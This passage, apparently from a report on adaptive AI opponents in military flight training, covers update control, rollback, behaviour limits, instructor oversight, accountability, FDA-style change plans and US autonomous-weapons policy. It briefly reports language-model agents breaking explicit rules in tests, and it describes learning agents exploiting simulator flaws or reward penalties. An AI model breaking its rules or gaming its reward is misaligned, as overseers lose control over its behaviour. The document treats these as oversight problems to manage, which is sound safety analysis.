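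If the school instead applies updates only between courses, the chance of a hasty attack stays at 25% no matter how many attacks the trainees defeat, and someone reviews the new weights before they are used. The disadvantage is that the opponent cannot respond during the course to a trick that trainees discover, and being able to respond is the best reason for letting it learn from them. For an advanced course, the school could apply updates every weekend. An officer who exploited a weakness on Tuesday could then use it again on Wednesday, but could not count on it the following Monday.

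Opponents that use language models need the same separation between the notes they write and the notes they read. The note-writer can add to a file every evening, but the opponent should not receive the new notes until the school releases them.

### From recorded fights to a new version

A controlled update could go through six steps:

1. The simulator records each fight, along with the opponent's version, the scenario and the trainee's experience.
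2. The learning algorithm trains a copy of the opponent, leaving the version in the simulator alone.
3. Staff test the copy, and experts watch some of its fights.
4. A named official approves the copy, rejects it or limits it to certain lessons.
5. The school installs the new version at the start of a course, for everyone on that course.
6. The old version stays available in case the new one has to go.

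The first step lets staff leave out misleading fights, such as those a trainee lost on purpose, and check whether most of the data came from one class or a few unusually keen pilots.

For the second and third steps, a school could borrow from AGENT, the Agent Generation & Evaluation Networked Testbed, which the Air Force Research Laboratory created for companies that build simulated enemy pilots. *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots* (Freeman, Watz and Bennett, 2019) describes how AGENT runs large batches of fights at high speed. Developers can vary the weapons, fuel and starting positions between runs. The enemy pilots fight software-controlled blue aircraft that respond to them. The testbed automatically measures the enemy pilots' performance and stores the results where all the developers can use them.

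Developers usually find faults by watching their agents fly. The presentation accompanying the paper, *AGENT* (Freeman, Watz and Bennett, 2019), calls developers unreliable observers because they are not experts in air combat. Automatic measurements help, but they cover only what someone has decided to measure. Several of the testbed's main features were new in 2019, and Freeman and colleagues said they could not yet tell whether these would bring the expected benefits.

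A school would do well to let instructors fly against a new version of the opponent first, then experienced pilots who are not on a graded course, and only then a whole cohort. Releasing it to part of a class, as software companies often do with a small share of their customers, would give some trainees a different opponent from others and make their results hard to compare.

Rolling an opponent back to an earlier version requires more than a copy of the old weights. If an opponent has learned to exploit a flaw in the missile model and the school reinstalls last month's version, the opponent will probably relearn the trick at the next update if the recordings it learned from are still in the training data. The school has to remove those fights or fix the flaw before learning resumes. If the opponent is a language model, the school also has to restore its old notes.

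A rollback in the middle of a course also changes the opponent for everyone on it, so the school should decide beforehand which faults justify one. If the opponent exploits a flaw in the simulator, a rollback is probably justified, because trainees are learning something false. If the new version is merely harder to beat than expected, the school could keep it for practice and use the old version for graded fights.

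### Limits on behaviour

A penalty in the reward function does not reliably prevent an agent from taking an action. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for a win and nothing for a defeat, and loses 10 for leaving its assigned airspace. It will score higher on average by leaving whenever that raises its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. To prevent this, the software has to block the action regardless of the reward.

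The simplest way to limit an agent is to remove forbidden actions before it chooses. Suppose an agent flying an aircraft would, in some situation, charge with 60% probability, fire from long range with 30% and turn away with 10%. If the software forbids charging, the other two probabilities become 75% and 25%. The aircraft will never charge, but it may fight badly because the agent has relied on charging in that situation and has had less practice at anything else. Developers can reduce this problem by applying the limit during training too.

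Many rules concern the combined result of several actions. If a fighter is flying at 300 metres per second straight toward the edge of its assigned airspace, a level 5 g turn will carry it nearly 1.9 km further before it stops getting closer to the edge. The software therefore has to predict where the aircraft could end up and intervene while there is still room to turn.

Other limits keep the opponent suited to the lesson. A school that uses dynamic scripting could set a minimum weight for each tactic. With four tactics and a total of 400 points, a minimum of 60 keeps the chance of a hasty attack at 15% or more, so trainees continue to face it even after they have learned to defeat it. The opponent is weaker because it sometimes repeats an attack that has repeatedly failed, but it is more useful for teaching trainees to respond to that attack.

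Doctrine often contains instructions that are hard to turn into rules, such as avoiding unnecessary risk. For the rules staff can write, they can count how often the software has to enforce each one. If a limit on leaving the airspace took effect in two fights out of 100 before an update and in 40 afterwards, the opponent has learned to try to leave more often. It will probably also act against doctrine where no rule stops it.

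Written instructions to a language model are much weaker than limits in software, since agents in Vaid's experiments and in the British cybersecurity tests sometimes broke explicit rules. In a cyber-defence exercise, the network should therefore block the simulated attacker from reaching the computers that run the exercise.

Developers can also confine learning to part of an opponent. In a prototype by van Oijen and Toubman, a handwritten state machine made the top-level decisions and called on learned behaviours for particular tasks. A neural network kept the aircraft in formation, and dynamic scripting handled the engagement with an enemy. A fault in the formation network could spoil the formation, but that network did not decide when to attack. However, most tactics matter during an engagement, so an opponent that learns only how to handle engagements can still learn many bad tactics.

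Black and Darken did the reverse, letting a learned manager decide where to fight while scripts controlled the units. Scripted top-level decisions are more useful to an instructor who has planned a particular lesson, because a script can guarantee that the enemy makes a hasty attack even if a learned component flies the aircraft during it.

All these limits reduce what the opponent can discover. Van Oijen and Toubman point out that the more closely a simulated force must follow human rules, the less freedom a learning algorithm has to find creative solutions. They expect developers to seek a balance by combining handwritten and learned parts in future opponents.

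### A library of frozen opponents

A school that mainly wants variety can instead keep a library of frozen opponents and choose a suitable one for each trainee. The US Air Force has been developing such a library in its Not So Grand Challenge project. In *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees*, Aptima announced a four-year contract to manage seven companies that build simulated enemy pilots and to create an automated "librarian" that matches these pilots to trainees.

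The idea came from a weakness in the project's earlier agents, each of which did well in some scenarios and badly in others. In Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program* (2021), Aptima's chief scientist, Jared Freeman, cited this as a reason for the Defense Department to be careful about spending all its money on a single AI. A library can use this unevenness, because an agent that is very bad at escorting bombers may still be a good opponent in a dogfighting lesson.

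The librarian treats the choice of opponent as a Markov decision process, a way of planning a series of choices when each one affects the options that follow. An invented example shows why planning ahead matters. A trainee has two sessions left and could practise reading the radar or evading missiles:

- A radar session has a 50% chance of teaching the skill, which is worth 1 point.
- An evasion session is worth 2 points if it succeeds. Its chance of success is 30% for a trainee who cannot read the radar and 80% for one who can.

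Looking only at the next session, evasion is the better choice, because it is worth 0.6 points on average and radar only 0.5. Over both sessions, starting with evasion and then choosing the best remaining option gives

0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.17

while starting with radar gives

0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.6

so the trainee should start with the radar. The calculation depends on knowing how much each session teaches people at each level of skill, and the project does not seem to have that information yet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2024) described the librarian as a prototype using "simulated stand-in data". A year later, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) used the same words.

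The opponents themselves have made more progress. In 2021, Freeman told Nextgov that the project was running its agents against other software, with no human trainees involved. In September 2024, two simulated enemy aircraft fought a person flying a simulator, and experts gave the agents an average of 66 points out of 84, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A second assessment in April 2025 added a bomber escort scenario to the dogfight. The laboratory reported average scores of at least 70% across these assessments. The scores measure how well the agents flew, so they don't show that pilots learn more from the agents.

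| | Library of frozen opponents | Opponent that learns during the course |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Many styles, but no new answer to a trick that trainees invent | May find a new answer, but may also settle on the one tactic that wins most often |
| Predictability | An instructor can try out each opponent before a lesson | The opponent may have changed since the instructor last saw it |
| Cost | Mostly before the course, to build and test each opponent | Mostly during the course, for repeated tests and supervision |

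A library may still be expensive, because each opponent needs testing in every scenario where the school plans to use it, and a change to the simulator's missiles could make all the opponents outdated at once. But the school can plan for these costs more easily and spread them over several courses.

The librarian can also make training unpredictable. Aptima intended it to choose the next scenario and opponent using performance data as they come in, so two pilots on the same course might face quite different opponents. But it gives its recommendations as a ranked list, and an instructor could choose an option other than the top one. For most courses this seems better than live learning, because the training still adapts to the trainee and somebody has checked every opponent.

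### What an instructor needs to see

In Teng and colleagues' experiment, experienced pilots could not reliably tell which of their opponents was learning. An instructor watching from a console probably couldn't either, so the console has to display which version of the opponent is flying and whether learning is switched on. The simulator should save the same information with the recording. The version number has to identify everything that affects the opponent's behaviour, including a language model's notes and any limits on the opponent's actions.

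The developers who asked for a deliberate pace of learning also proposed that each agent carry a description of what it can do, under which conditions, how reliably, and at what cost. An entry for the enemy in the missile lesson might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Flies one fighter that fires from long range and turns away |
| Conditions | One or two trainees; enemy starts at least 80 km away |
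| Reliability | One tactical failure in 40 fights |
| Cost of changes | Two days of an expert's time for each new scenario |
| Version | 3.2, which replaced 3.1 on 4 January |
| Changes since 3.1 | Fires 5 km earlier on average; no new tactics |

The last two rows were added because a learning opponent needs them. The reliability figure means about a 40% chance of at least one failure in a day of 20 fights, which may be a reason to have an instructor standing by. The figure applies only to version 3.2, so updating the opponent without updating the figure makes the entry misleading.

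During a lesson, a summary such as "fires 5 km earlier on average" is more useful to an instructor than a list of changed weights, because it describes something the trainees will notice. Staff can base such summaries on the comparisons they already make to measure drift.

The instructor needs an explanation to understand a particular action. AGENT has a graphical display where agents report or explain what they are doing. Its developers found the display useful for assessing agents and expected it to help in debriefings. Freeman and colleagues also describe agents from Discovery Machine, one of the companies involved. These agents have built-in explanations, and experts can follow them visually while the program is running.

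How far an instructor can trust an explanation of an opponent's action depends on how the opponent works. With dynamic scripting, the display can show the rule that caused the action. With a neural network, it might show that the estimated value of firing was 0.7 and that of turning away was 0.5, which is accurate but doesn't explain why firing had the higher value. A language model can give fluent reasons that may have had little to do with its choice.

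Neither the testbed paper nor the presentation reports a test of whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do next. Researchers could test this fairly easily by pausing recordings just before the opponent makes a decision and asking instructors to predict it. Half the instructors would first see the agent's explanations for its earlier actions. The other half should spend the same amount of time watching extra fights, because practice alone may improve predictions.

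The researchers should also ask the instructors how confident they are. An explanation that makes instructors more confident but no more accurate could do harm, because an instructor who expects the opponent to turn away may wait too long to step in. The result would apply only to the versions in the test, since an instructor who has learned to predict one version may be wrong about the next.

### Stepping in

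An instructor who dislikes what the opponent is doing needs several ways to respond. Switching off learning stops the opponent from changing further but doesn't correct its current behaviour. To correct that, the instructor might order a different tactic, switch the opponent's aircraft to a simple script or fly it manually. The script should be able to take over in any situation, because the instructor may need it while the aircraft is in a steep dive with a missile behind it.

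Learning opponents are supposed to make it unnecessary for staff to take over by hand. In the presentation by Freeman and colleagues, Discovery Machine reports that its agents have cut the workload of the staff who run exercises by a factor of ten. If a school responds by giving each operator ten times as many aircraft, the operator will have little time to notice that one is behaving strangely. A school that relies on people to step in has to set aside some of the time it saves for watching the agents.

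Interventions can also corrupt the training data. Suppose an opponent charges at a trainee, the instructor takes control of the opponent and turns it away, and the opponent later wins. If the recording does not show who was flying, the algorithm may credit the charge with the win. The simulator should mark when the instructor took control, and the school should leave the rest of the fight out of the data.

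### Who answers for a tactic nobody wrote

When people write an opponent by hand, a training specialist, a subject matter expert and a programmer are each responsible for part of it. A learned opponent may adopt a tactic that its air force forbids and that none of them wrote. But people still chose the reward function, the fights it learned from and the limits on its actions, and somebody approved the result.

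A school can settle responsibility in advance by naming who is responsible for each of these decisions. If the enemy fighter charges at a trainee even though a limit forbids it, the programmers have to explain why the limit failed. If nobody wrote such a limit, the expert who was supposed to list what the real force would never do has to explain the omission. If the tests had shown the behaviour and the school released the opponent anyway, the official who approved it has to justify that choice.

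Even when everyone has worked carefully, the opponent will sometimes do something that no test revealed. The official who allowed it to learn during that course should be responsible, because that official accepted the risk of surprises on the trainees' behalf. It would be unfair to blame the instructor on duty, who may have had only a few seconds to react to a tactic nobody had seen.

Responsibility is less clear when a company supplies the opponent and it learns from the school's trainees. The company could blame the school's data, and the school could blame the company's algorithm. Finding the cause requires the original version, every update and the fights behind each one, so the contract should specify who keeps these records and who may inspect them.

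Freeman and colleagues list "blame/credit assignment" among the strengths of Discovery Machine's agents. This means finding the part of an agent's strategy that led to success or failure, so that the agent can adapt. Finding that part can help an investigation, but it does not show who should have prevented the failure.

### Separating the trainee's mistake from the opponent's change

After a missile hits a trainee, the instructor has to work out why. The trainee may have turned too late, or the opponent may have learned to fire at a better moment. A simulator that saves the complete state of a fight can help separate these causes. Staff rerun the fight many times from the moment before the launch, using the old and new versions of the opponent, and both the trainee's late turn and the turn the textbook recommends.

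Here are two possible sets of results, as the percentage of reruns in which the missile hits:

| | Old opponent, late turn | Old opponent, textbook turn | New opponent, late turn | New opponent, textbook turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 30% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Second case | 30% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

In the first case, turning late raises the trainee's chance of being hit by 20 percentage points against either opponent, while the update raises it by 50 points whichever way the trainee turns. The instructor should mention the late turn but should not treat the hit as a sign that the trainee has got worse. The textbook may also need revising if the real enemy could fire the same way.

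In the second case, the textbook turn works as well as before, but the opponent has learned to exploit a mistake that the old version often missed. The trainee has a real fault to correct, even though the same flying would probably have succeeded last month.

This method works best over a few seconds, because the trainee's recorded turn was a response to the original opponent, and a real pilot would react differently if another version did something else. For longer stretches, staff would have to use a simulated pilot or ask a person to fly the situation again. Measurements that do not depend on the opponent, such as the time between the missile warning and the turn, are useful because the instructor can compare them across versions.

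### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software that uses AI. If a manufacturer had to apply again for every change, improving the software would be slow and expensive. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

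The agency first finalised this guidance on 3 December 2024, when it added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. The current version dates from August 2025. It only makes recommendations, so manufacturers do not have to use such a plan.

A plan has three parts, which a training school could adapt:

| Part of the plan | For medical software | For the enemy in the missile lesson |
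|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | The modifications the manufacturer expects to make | May change its firing range between 50 and 70 km, and how often it uses each approved tactic |
| Method | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the software, evaluate it and release updates | Which fights count as training data, which tests each version must pass, and when the school installs it |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Trainees may meet fewer hasty attacks, so no tactic may fall below 15% |

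Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan can cover automatic or manual updates, whether they apply everywhere or only at certain sites. A change outside the plan may still require a new application. According to Healthcare Dive, changes must also stay within the device's intended use. For a school, this would mean that an opponent approved for practice could not be used in graded fights, whatever it had learned.

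Such a plan would be a compromise between approving every update separately and treating everything the opponent learns as normal operation. An official would approve a range of behaviour and a procedure for testing updates. The school could then install 40 updates within that range without seeking approval for each one. If the opponent started firing from 45 km, outside the approved range, the school would have to stop and ask for approval.

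The comparison has limits. Software that looks for tumours can be checked against later diagnoses, but nobody has a similar standard for how an opponent should fight in order to teach well. Trainees also change their behaviour as the opponent improves, whereas tumours do not respond to better software. The manufacturer has to describe its changes beforehand, but people often want a learning opponent because it may do something they did not foresee. A plan of this kind is much better suited to an opponent that adjusts its timing or mix of known tactics than to one that invents new tactics.

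An international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Language models may need further rules, and in October 2026 the FDA made draft advice on generative AI one of its priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For now, a school whose opponents keep written notes would have to decide for itself which changes to those notes count as an update.

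## When learned tactics and agents leave the simulator

What an agent learns can leave the simulator in two ways. People may adopt a tactic that the agent discovered, or engineers may move the agent itself to another simulator or to an aircraft. A pilot can still decide not to use an adopted tactic, but an agent that controls an aircraft acts on whatever it learned. If an update to a simulated opponent goes wrong, a training school can reinstall an earlier version, but it is much harder to make pilots unlearn a bad tactic, and a real aircraft that crashes cannot be reset.

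### Searching for manoeuvres nobody has flown

In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) used machine learning to look for new manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could keep turning at angles where most aircraft would stall. Their method, a learning classifier system, develops if-then rules through simulated fights. Unlike dynamic scripting, it can create rules that no expert wrote.

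Each rule is a short string of symbols. A condition might have three symbols, which record whether the enemy is ahead, close and slower. The condition 1#0 means that the enemy is ahead and not slower, at any distance, because # matches anything. The action might be 01, the code for one of four turns. The program creates new rules by evolutionary search. For example, it can cut the rules 1#0→01 and 011→10 after the second symbol and swap the ends, which produces 1#1→10 and 010→01.

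In the project's earlier work, the simulated X-31 fought an opponent with a fixed strategy and learned to exploit its own unusual agility. Test pilots liked the results but pointed out that a real enemy would not keep flying the same way, so Smith and colleagues let both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting manoeuvres, but it became hard to tell whether either was improving, because each faced an opponent that was also learning. A learning opponent can hide a trainee's progress in the same way.

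DARPA later tried something similar for whole brigades in a programme called COMBAT (Constructive Machine-learning Battles with Adversary Tactics). According to DARPA, the people who play the enemy in Army wargames rely on long-established tactics. COMBAT was meant to model an enemy brigade that adapts to what American forces do, and so investigate how a real enemy's tactics might evolve. It was also meant to explain its recommendations and prompt the American side to develop new tactics. *COMBAT* (2023), a notice from DOT&E, the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, gives the same aims and lists Paul Zablocky as project lead.

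DARPA's page now marks the programme as complete, but describes only COMBAT's goals. It has no information on whether the software worked, whether the Army uses it, or whether it produced any new tactics. COMBAT is therefore good evidence that the US military wanted agents to discover tactics, but it does not yet show that they can do so well enough for soldiers to rely on the results.

### Why a winning tactic can fail outside

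A program that searches through many tactics will find some that look good only by chance. Suppose it tests 1,000 tactics in 20 fights each, and every tactic has a true win rate of 50%. There is a 72% chance that at least one of them wins 17 or more fights. In new fights, that tactic would still win only about half the time.

Running more fights exposes that kind of luck. It does not expose errors in the simulator, which are the same in every fight, and a search tends to pick out the tactics that the simulator overrates. If the true win rates of the tactics have a standard deviation of *s*, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the share of a tactic's apparent advantage that is likely to be real is

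s² / (s² + e²)

assuming that both follow a bell curve and are unrelated. If *s* and *e* are both 5 percentage points, a tactic that looks 20 points better than average is probably about 10 points better. If the simulator's errors are twice as large, the real advantage is probably only 4 points. The simulator does not need an outright bug for this to happen, only ordinary inaccuracy and a program that tries a great many options.

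Some tactics work for an agent but not for a person. The agent that won DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials was very good at head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. It also had its enemy's exact position at all times, which no pilot does. Its success was therefore poor evidence that pilots should fly the same way.

Before a tactic goes into a manual, people can check it in several ways, each of which catches different problems:

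| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New fights in the same simulator | Lucky results | Errors in the simulator |
| A simulator that another team built | Errors in the first simulator | Errors that both share, such as the same wrong estimate of an enemy missile |
| Opponents who know the tactic and try to beat it | Tactics that work only as a surprise | Answers that only the real enemy would think of |
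| Pilots flying the tactic in a simulator | Timing or workload that people can't manage | Physical strain and unreliable sensors |
| Aircraft flying it in an exercise | Problems with handling, sensors and communication | The effects of real weapons and a real enemy |

In the US Air Force, units can propose new tactics, and review boards decide which proposals to test before the manuals change. A pilot can usually explain why a proposed tactic should work, but an agent's tactic often comes with only a win rate, which is why COMBAT's aim of explaining its recommendations matters. If the explanation is that the enemy turns too late, reviewers can make the enemy turn earlier and see whether the advantage disappears.

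### How a good agent goes wrong in a new setting

When the agent itself leaves the simulator, there is no longer a pilot who might notice that a tactic isn't working. The agent learned responses that suited the simulator, and the same responses can have different effects elsewhere.

Suppose an agent is 10 degrees off its intended heading. It orders a turn of *k* times the error, and the aircraft turns by *g* times what the agent ordered. The error that remains is

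(1 − k × g) × old error

In the training simulator the aircraft's response strength *g* is 1, so the agent learns to set its correction factor *k* to 1, which removes the whole error in a single correction. In an aircraft that responds twice as strongly, the same correction swings the nose from 10 degrees on one side to 10 degrees on the other, and the next correction swings it back. If the aircraft responds even more strongly, each swing is bigger than the last. The agent has not changed, and it still performs as well as before in the original simulator.

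This can also happen when an agent moves to another simulator. If the new simulator holds each order for twice as long before accepting the next one, the aircraft turns twice as far, even if both model the aircraft identically. Selmonaj and colleagues' agents made such a move to VR-Forces, so their earlier win rate may not hold there.

Differences in sensors and weapons cause similar trouble. An agent that always knew the enemy's exact position in training may react to every random change in a noisy radar track, and may do something senseless when the track disappears. If missiles are less reliable in the new setting, an agent that has stopped learning will keep firing from distances that worked in training. An agent that kept learning might eventually correct this, but in a real aircraft it would have to make the mistakes first.

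### Training under varied physics

One remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training. The aircraft might be heavier or slower to respond in one run, and its sensors noisier in another. The agent therefore has to find behaviour that works reasonably well in all these versions.

In the heading example, suppose the aircraft's response varies during training from half the original strength to twice that strength. The setting that does best in the worst case is *k* = 0.8. The table shows how much of the error remains after one correction:

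| Strength of the aircraft's response | Agent trained on one version (*k* = 1) | Agent trained on varied versions (*k* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 50% | 60% |
| Same as the original | 0% | 20% |
| Twice the original | 100%, on the other side | 60%, on the other side |
| 2.6 times the original | 160%, on the other side | 108%, on the other side |

The second agent performs worse in the original simulator but can handle an aircraft that would swing from side to side under the first agent's control. At 2.6 times the original strength, outside its training range, its errors grow too. Developers could widen the range, but to cover everything from a fifth of the original strength to five times as much, the agent would have to make such cautious corrections that each would leave 92% of the error in the worst cases.

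The method also helps only with differences that someone thought to vary. If developers randomise the aircraft's weight and engine power but give every version the same perfect radar, the agent will still depend on perfect radar.

Agents with a memory can adapt better when the real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one. If the aircraft turns 20 degrees when the agent ordered 10, the agent can halve its next order. It does this without further training. Its weights stay frozen, and it starts from scratch on the next flight.

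### From simulated dogfights to a modified F-16

The AlphaDogfight Trials did not test any of this, because the agents competed in the simulator they had trained for. The winner, built by Heron Systems, won all five of its fights against a human F-16 pilot. It had finished learning by then, but the pilot still could not adapt in time to beat it.

DARPA then moved from simulation to real flight in stages, in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In December 2022, AI agents first flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could control it. The enemies and weapons were still simulated, which makes failures easier to diagnose. If an agent beats an enemy in the simulator but loses to the same simulated enemy in the air, the cause must lie in the aircraft, its systems or the weather. DARPA reported no major problems but did find some differences from the simulated results,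 as it had expected.

In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish the score, so the flights are better evidence that an agent can manoeuvre safely near another aircraft than that it can win.

Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers ran this update process, and DARPA did not describe the agents as learning in the air. The agents were probably frozen during each flight, but the number of software changes does not prove it, because an agent's weights could change in flight without any change to its code. To settle the question, the test team would need to confirm that the weights were the same after landing as before take-off.

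### Trials on the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has moved from simulation to flight tests in an operational type of fighter, the Gripen E. In May and June 2025, an agent from the defence company Helsing flew the aircraft in three trials with a pilot on board. In the last trial, the agent faced a real Gripen D.

Saab has since flown its own agents, as Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported on 11 November 2026. In the trials, an agent controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. The agents build up millions of simulated flight hours in what Saab calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy. Saab says the Gripen E's software design lets it fly new AI programs without a special experimental aircraft. The company plans to test the agents in more kinds of scenarios, and sees them either helping a pilot in the cockpit or flying unmanned aircraft alongside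 a piloted one.

According to Halldale Group, the agents' ability in this kind of combat has now been "validated under real flight conditions". Halldale does not state how many flights there were, what the results were, or whether the enemy was real or simulated, so it is hard to know how much this validation covers. An agent could handle the aircraft well and still depend on the simulated enemy behaving as it did in training.

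It is also unclear whether the agents kept learning in flight. The report says they learned through "continuous evaluation" of their actions, but this refers to their training in simulation. Everything in the description would fit agents that were trained offline and then frozen. Freezing them would also be the practical choice, since a few hours in the air add almost nothing to millions of simulated ones, and an agent that changed in flight would no longer be the one Saab had tested on the ground.

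### What US policy requires when a weapon changes

An agent in an armed aircraft is subject to different rules from one in a simulator. The main US policy is *DoDD 3000.09* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026).

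The directive may have changed since then. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 2023 requirements are therefore a guide to US policy, but may not be the exact rules in force in December 2026.

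The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system from it. The directive therefore doesn't cover a simulated opponent or a pilot who adopts a tactic from one. It does cover an agent that learned to fight in a simulator once someone builds it into a weapon.

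The 2023 rules on changes do not distinguish between code that a programmer rewrote and a weight that an algorithm adjusted. After a weapon's initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate checks to ensure that critical safety features still work. The tests must identify new operating states, or modes in which the weapon can run. DOT&E can order extra tests of each new or revised state. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need operational testing again.

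Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. There are exceptions, such as some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval.

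For a weapon that needed senior approval in the first place, the two requirements would probably work out like this:

| What happens after fielding | Further testing | New senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the agent, and it behaves much as before | Yes, to check that critical safety features still work | Probably not |
| Retraining gives the weapon a new operating state | Yes, with extra tests if DOT&E orders them | Only if the change falls outside the earlier approval |
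| The agent learns to do something substantially different from what officials approved | Yes | Yes |
| The agent stays frozen, but the enemy finds new countermeasures | If monitoring shows a need | Possibly, for a modified version designed to meet them |

On this reading, the directive makes a weapon that learns in the field very hard to operate, though it does not ban one. A weapon that adjusted its weights after every mission would need checks each time. If it learned during a mission, nobody could test the changes before it acted on them. Developers could argue that the officials had approved the learning process along with everything it might produce, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with the words "any further changes".

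The rules are easiest to apply to software with a written list of states, such as Toubman's state machines, because testers can compare the list before and after a change. A neural network may have no such list, and retraining can shift the point at which it attacks or withdraws without adding a recognizable new state. The directive also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but does not specify how testers should find it.

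The 2023 policy does encourage some kinds of change. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and senior officials must verify before fielding that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The policy thus favours quick updates by people who test the result, which is close to learning between sessions with a check before each release.

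The White House memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system on which American forces depend without federal knowledge and approval. A supplier that sent newly learned weights to a fielded system without telling anyone would seem to violate this. But the memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would prevent accidents if the update shortened testing. Gallego also warned that adversaries might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. If a weapon learned from its encounters, adversaries could also do this by teaching it bad tactics, just as a trainee can teach a simulated opponent to rely on a bad shot.

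A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require systems to allow operators to intervene and to record how they select targets. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help testers tell an isolated fault from one that began with an update.

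The draft relies heavily on DOT&E, which would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
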